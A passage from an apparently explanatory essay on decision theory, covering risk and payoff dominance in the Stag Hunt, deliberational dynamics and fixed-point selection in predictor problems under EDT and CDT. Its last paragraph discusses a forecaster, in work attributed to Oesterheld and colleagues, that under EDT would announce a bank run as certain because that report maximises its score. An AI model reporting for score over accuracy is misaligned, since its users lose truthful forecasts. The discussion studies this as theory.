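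In the predictor example, deviating from A costs the agent 1 and the predictor 1, for a product of 1. Deviating from B costs them 0.5 and 1, for a product of 0.5. Risk dominance therefore selects A. Payoff dominance doesn't decide between A and B, because the predictor earns 1 either way. The two criteria conflict in the Stag Hunt if we raise the value of a hare from 1 to 1.5:

| | Payoff to each hunter | Loss from deviating alone | Product of losses |
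|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both catch hares | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Payoff dominance selects the stag, and risk dominance selects the hares. A hunter should go for the stag only if the probability that the other will join in is above 0.75, so caution is reasonable. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later dropped it from his own version of the theory. Either criterion settles what the hunters should do only if each expects the other to use it too.

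### Letting deliberation decide

In Skyrms's deliberational dynamics, the agent keeps shifting probability towards the actions that look better than average, and doesn't need to compare equilibria. In 2008, Frank Arntzenius used a similar idea to build a version of causal decision theory in which a rational agent's deliberation has to end at an equilibrium. EDT and CDT assign the same values in the predictor example, so either kind of agent can deliberate this way.

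An agent that starts with x = 0.6 expects a forecast of A, values A at 1, and moves to certainty of A. One that starts at 0.4 likewise moves to certainty of B. If the agent starts exactly undecided, the result depends on how the predictor breaks ties, since A is better when the predictor forecasts it more than a third of the time. Deliberation therefore eliminates the mixed point and leaves the other two, and which one the agent reaches depends on its initial inclination. In the ordinary 5-and-10 problem, by contrast, every starting point except certainty of the 5 led to the 10.

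More starting points can lead to a worse equilibrium than to a better one. If a more cautious predictor forecast A only when x was above 0.9, nine tenths of the starting points would lead to B, although A's payoff is twice as large. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of research on forecasts of this kind, likewise concludes that a stable point can be a suboptimal equilibrium. Several equilibria may also be stable, in which case a theorist needs another rule to choose among them. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) defines stable fixed points by the direction in which nearby values move, and then selects the smallest.

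One can also accept whichever fixed point the procedure returns. Agents with a reflective oracle then play the equilibrium built into their oracle, and if a search constructs that oracle, the search order determines the equilibrium. For a forecaster that corrects itself repeatedly, the starting value determines the fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this for AI systems, since a system that reaches a fixed point by repeated correction hasn't chosen it to serve a goal. But nothing favours a good outcome, and whoever sets the starting value or the search order chooses the fixed point, perhaps without knowing it.

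### Could the agent choose for itself?

Suppose the agent first selects a fixed point and then acts on it. Selecting the A point seems to be worth 1 and selecting the B point 0.5, so the agent should select A. This reasoning works if the predictor makes its forecast after the selection and takes it into account. The selection is then itself a 5-and-10 problem with the same payoffs, and the agent selects correctly as long as its conditional values are right.

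If the predictor forecasts from the agent's probabilities *before* the selection, the extra step doesn't help. Let y be the probability that the agent selects the A point. Since it then takes A, its overall probability of taking A is also y. Whenever y is below one half, the predictor forecasts B, so selecting the A point is worth 0. The choice between points has the same three fixed points as the original choice, and adding further levels of selection would only repeat the problem.

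An agent that selects A when its selection does affect the forecast still follows EDT, because selecting is another act, which the agent values by conditioning on it. It also follows EDT afterwards, since A is the better act given a forecast of A. But EDT ranks acts by the probabilities an agent already has, and does not specify which of several consistent sets of probabilities the agent should have. A rule that does so by picking out a fixed point adds to EDT without contradicting it.

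Choosing probabilities by their payoff raises a separate problem. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a forecaster that believes its report directly affects its score but is only evidence about the outcome's probability. If it uses CDT and requires its report to be ratifiable, it reports a fixed point. If it uses EDT, it reports whatever has the highest expected score given that report, which in the bank example means announcing that a run is certain. Choosing a report this way is ordinary EDT. But if the agent chose its beliefs this way, it would be certain of something that has a probability of 0.946, and the conditional values that EDT needs would come from beliefs it had adopted for their payoff.
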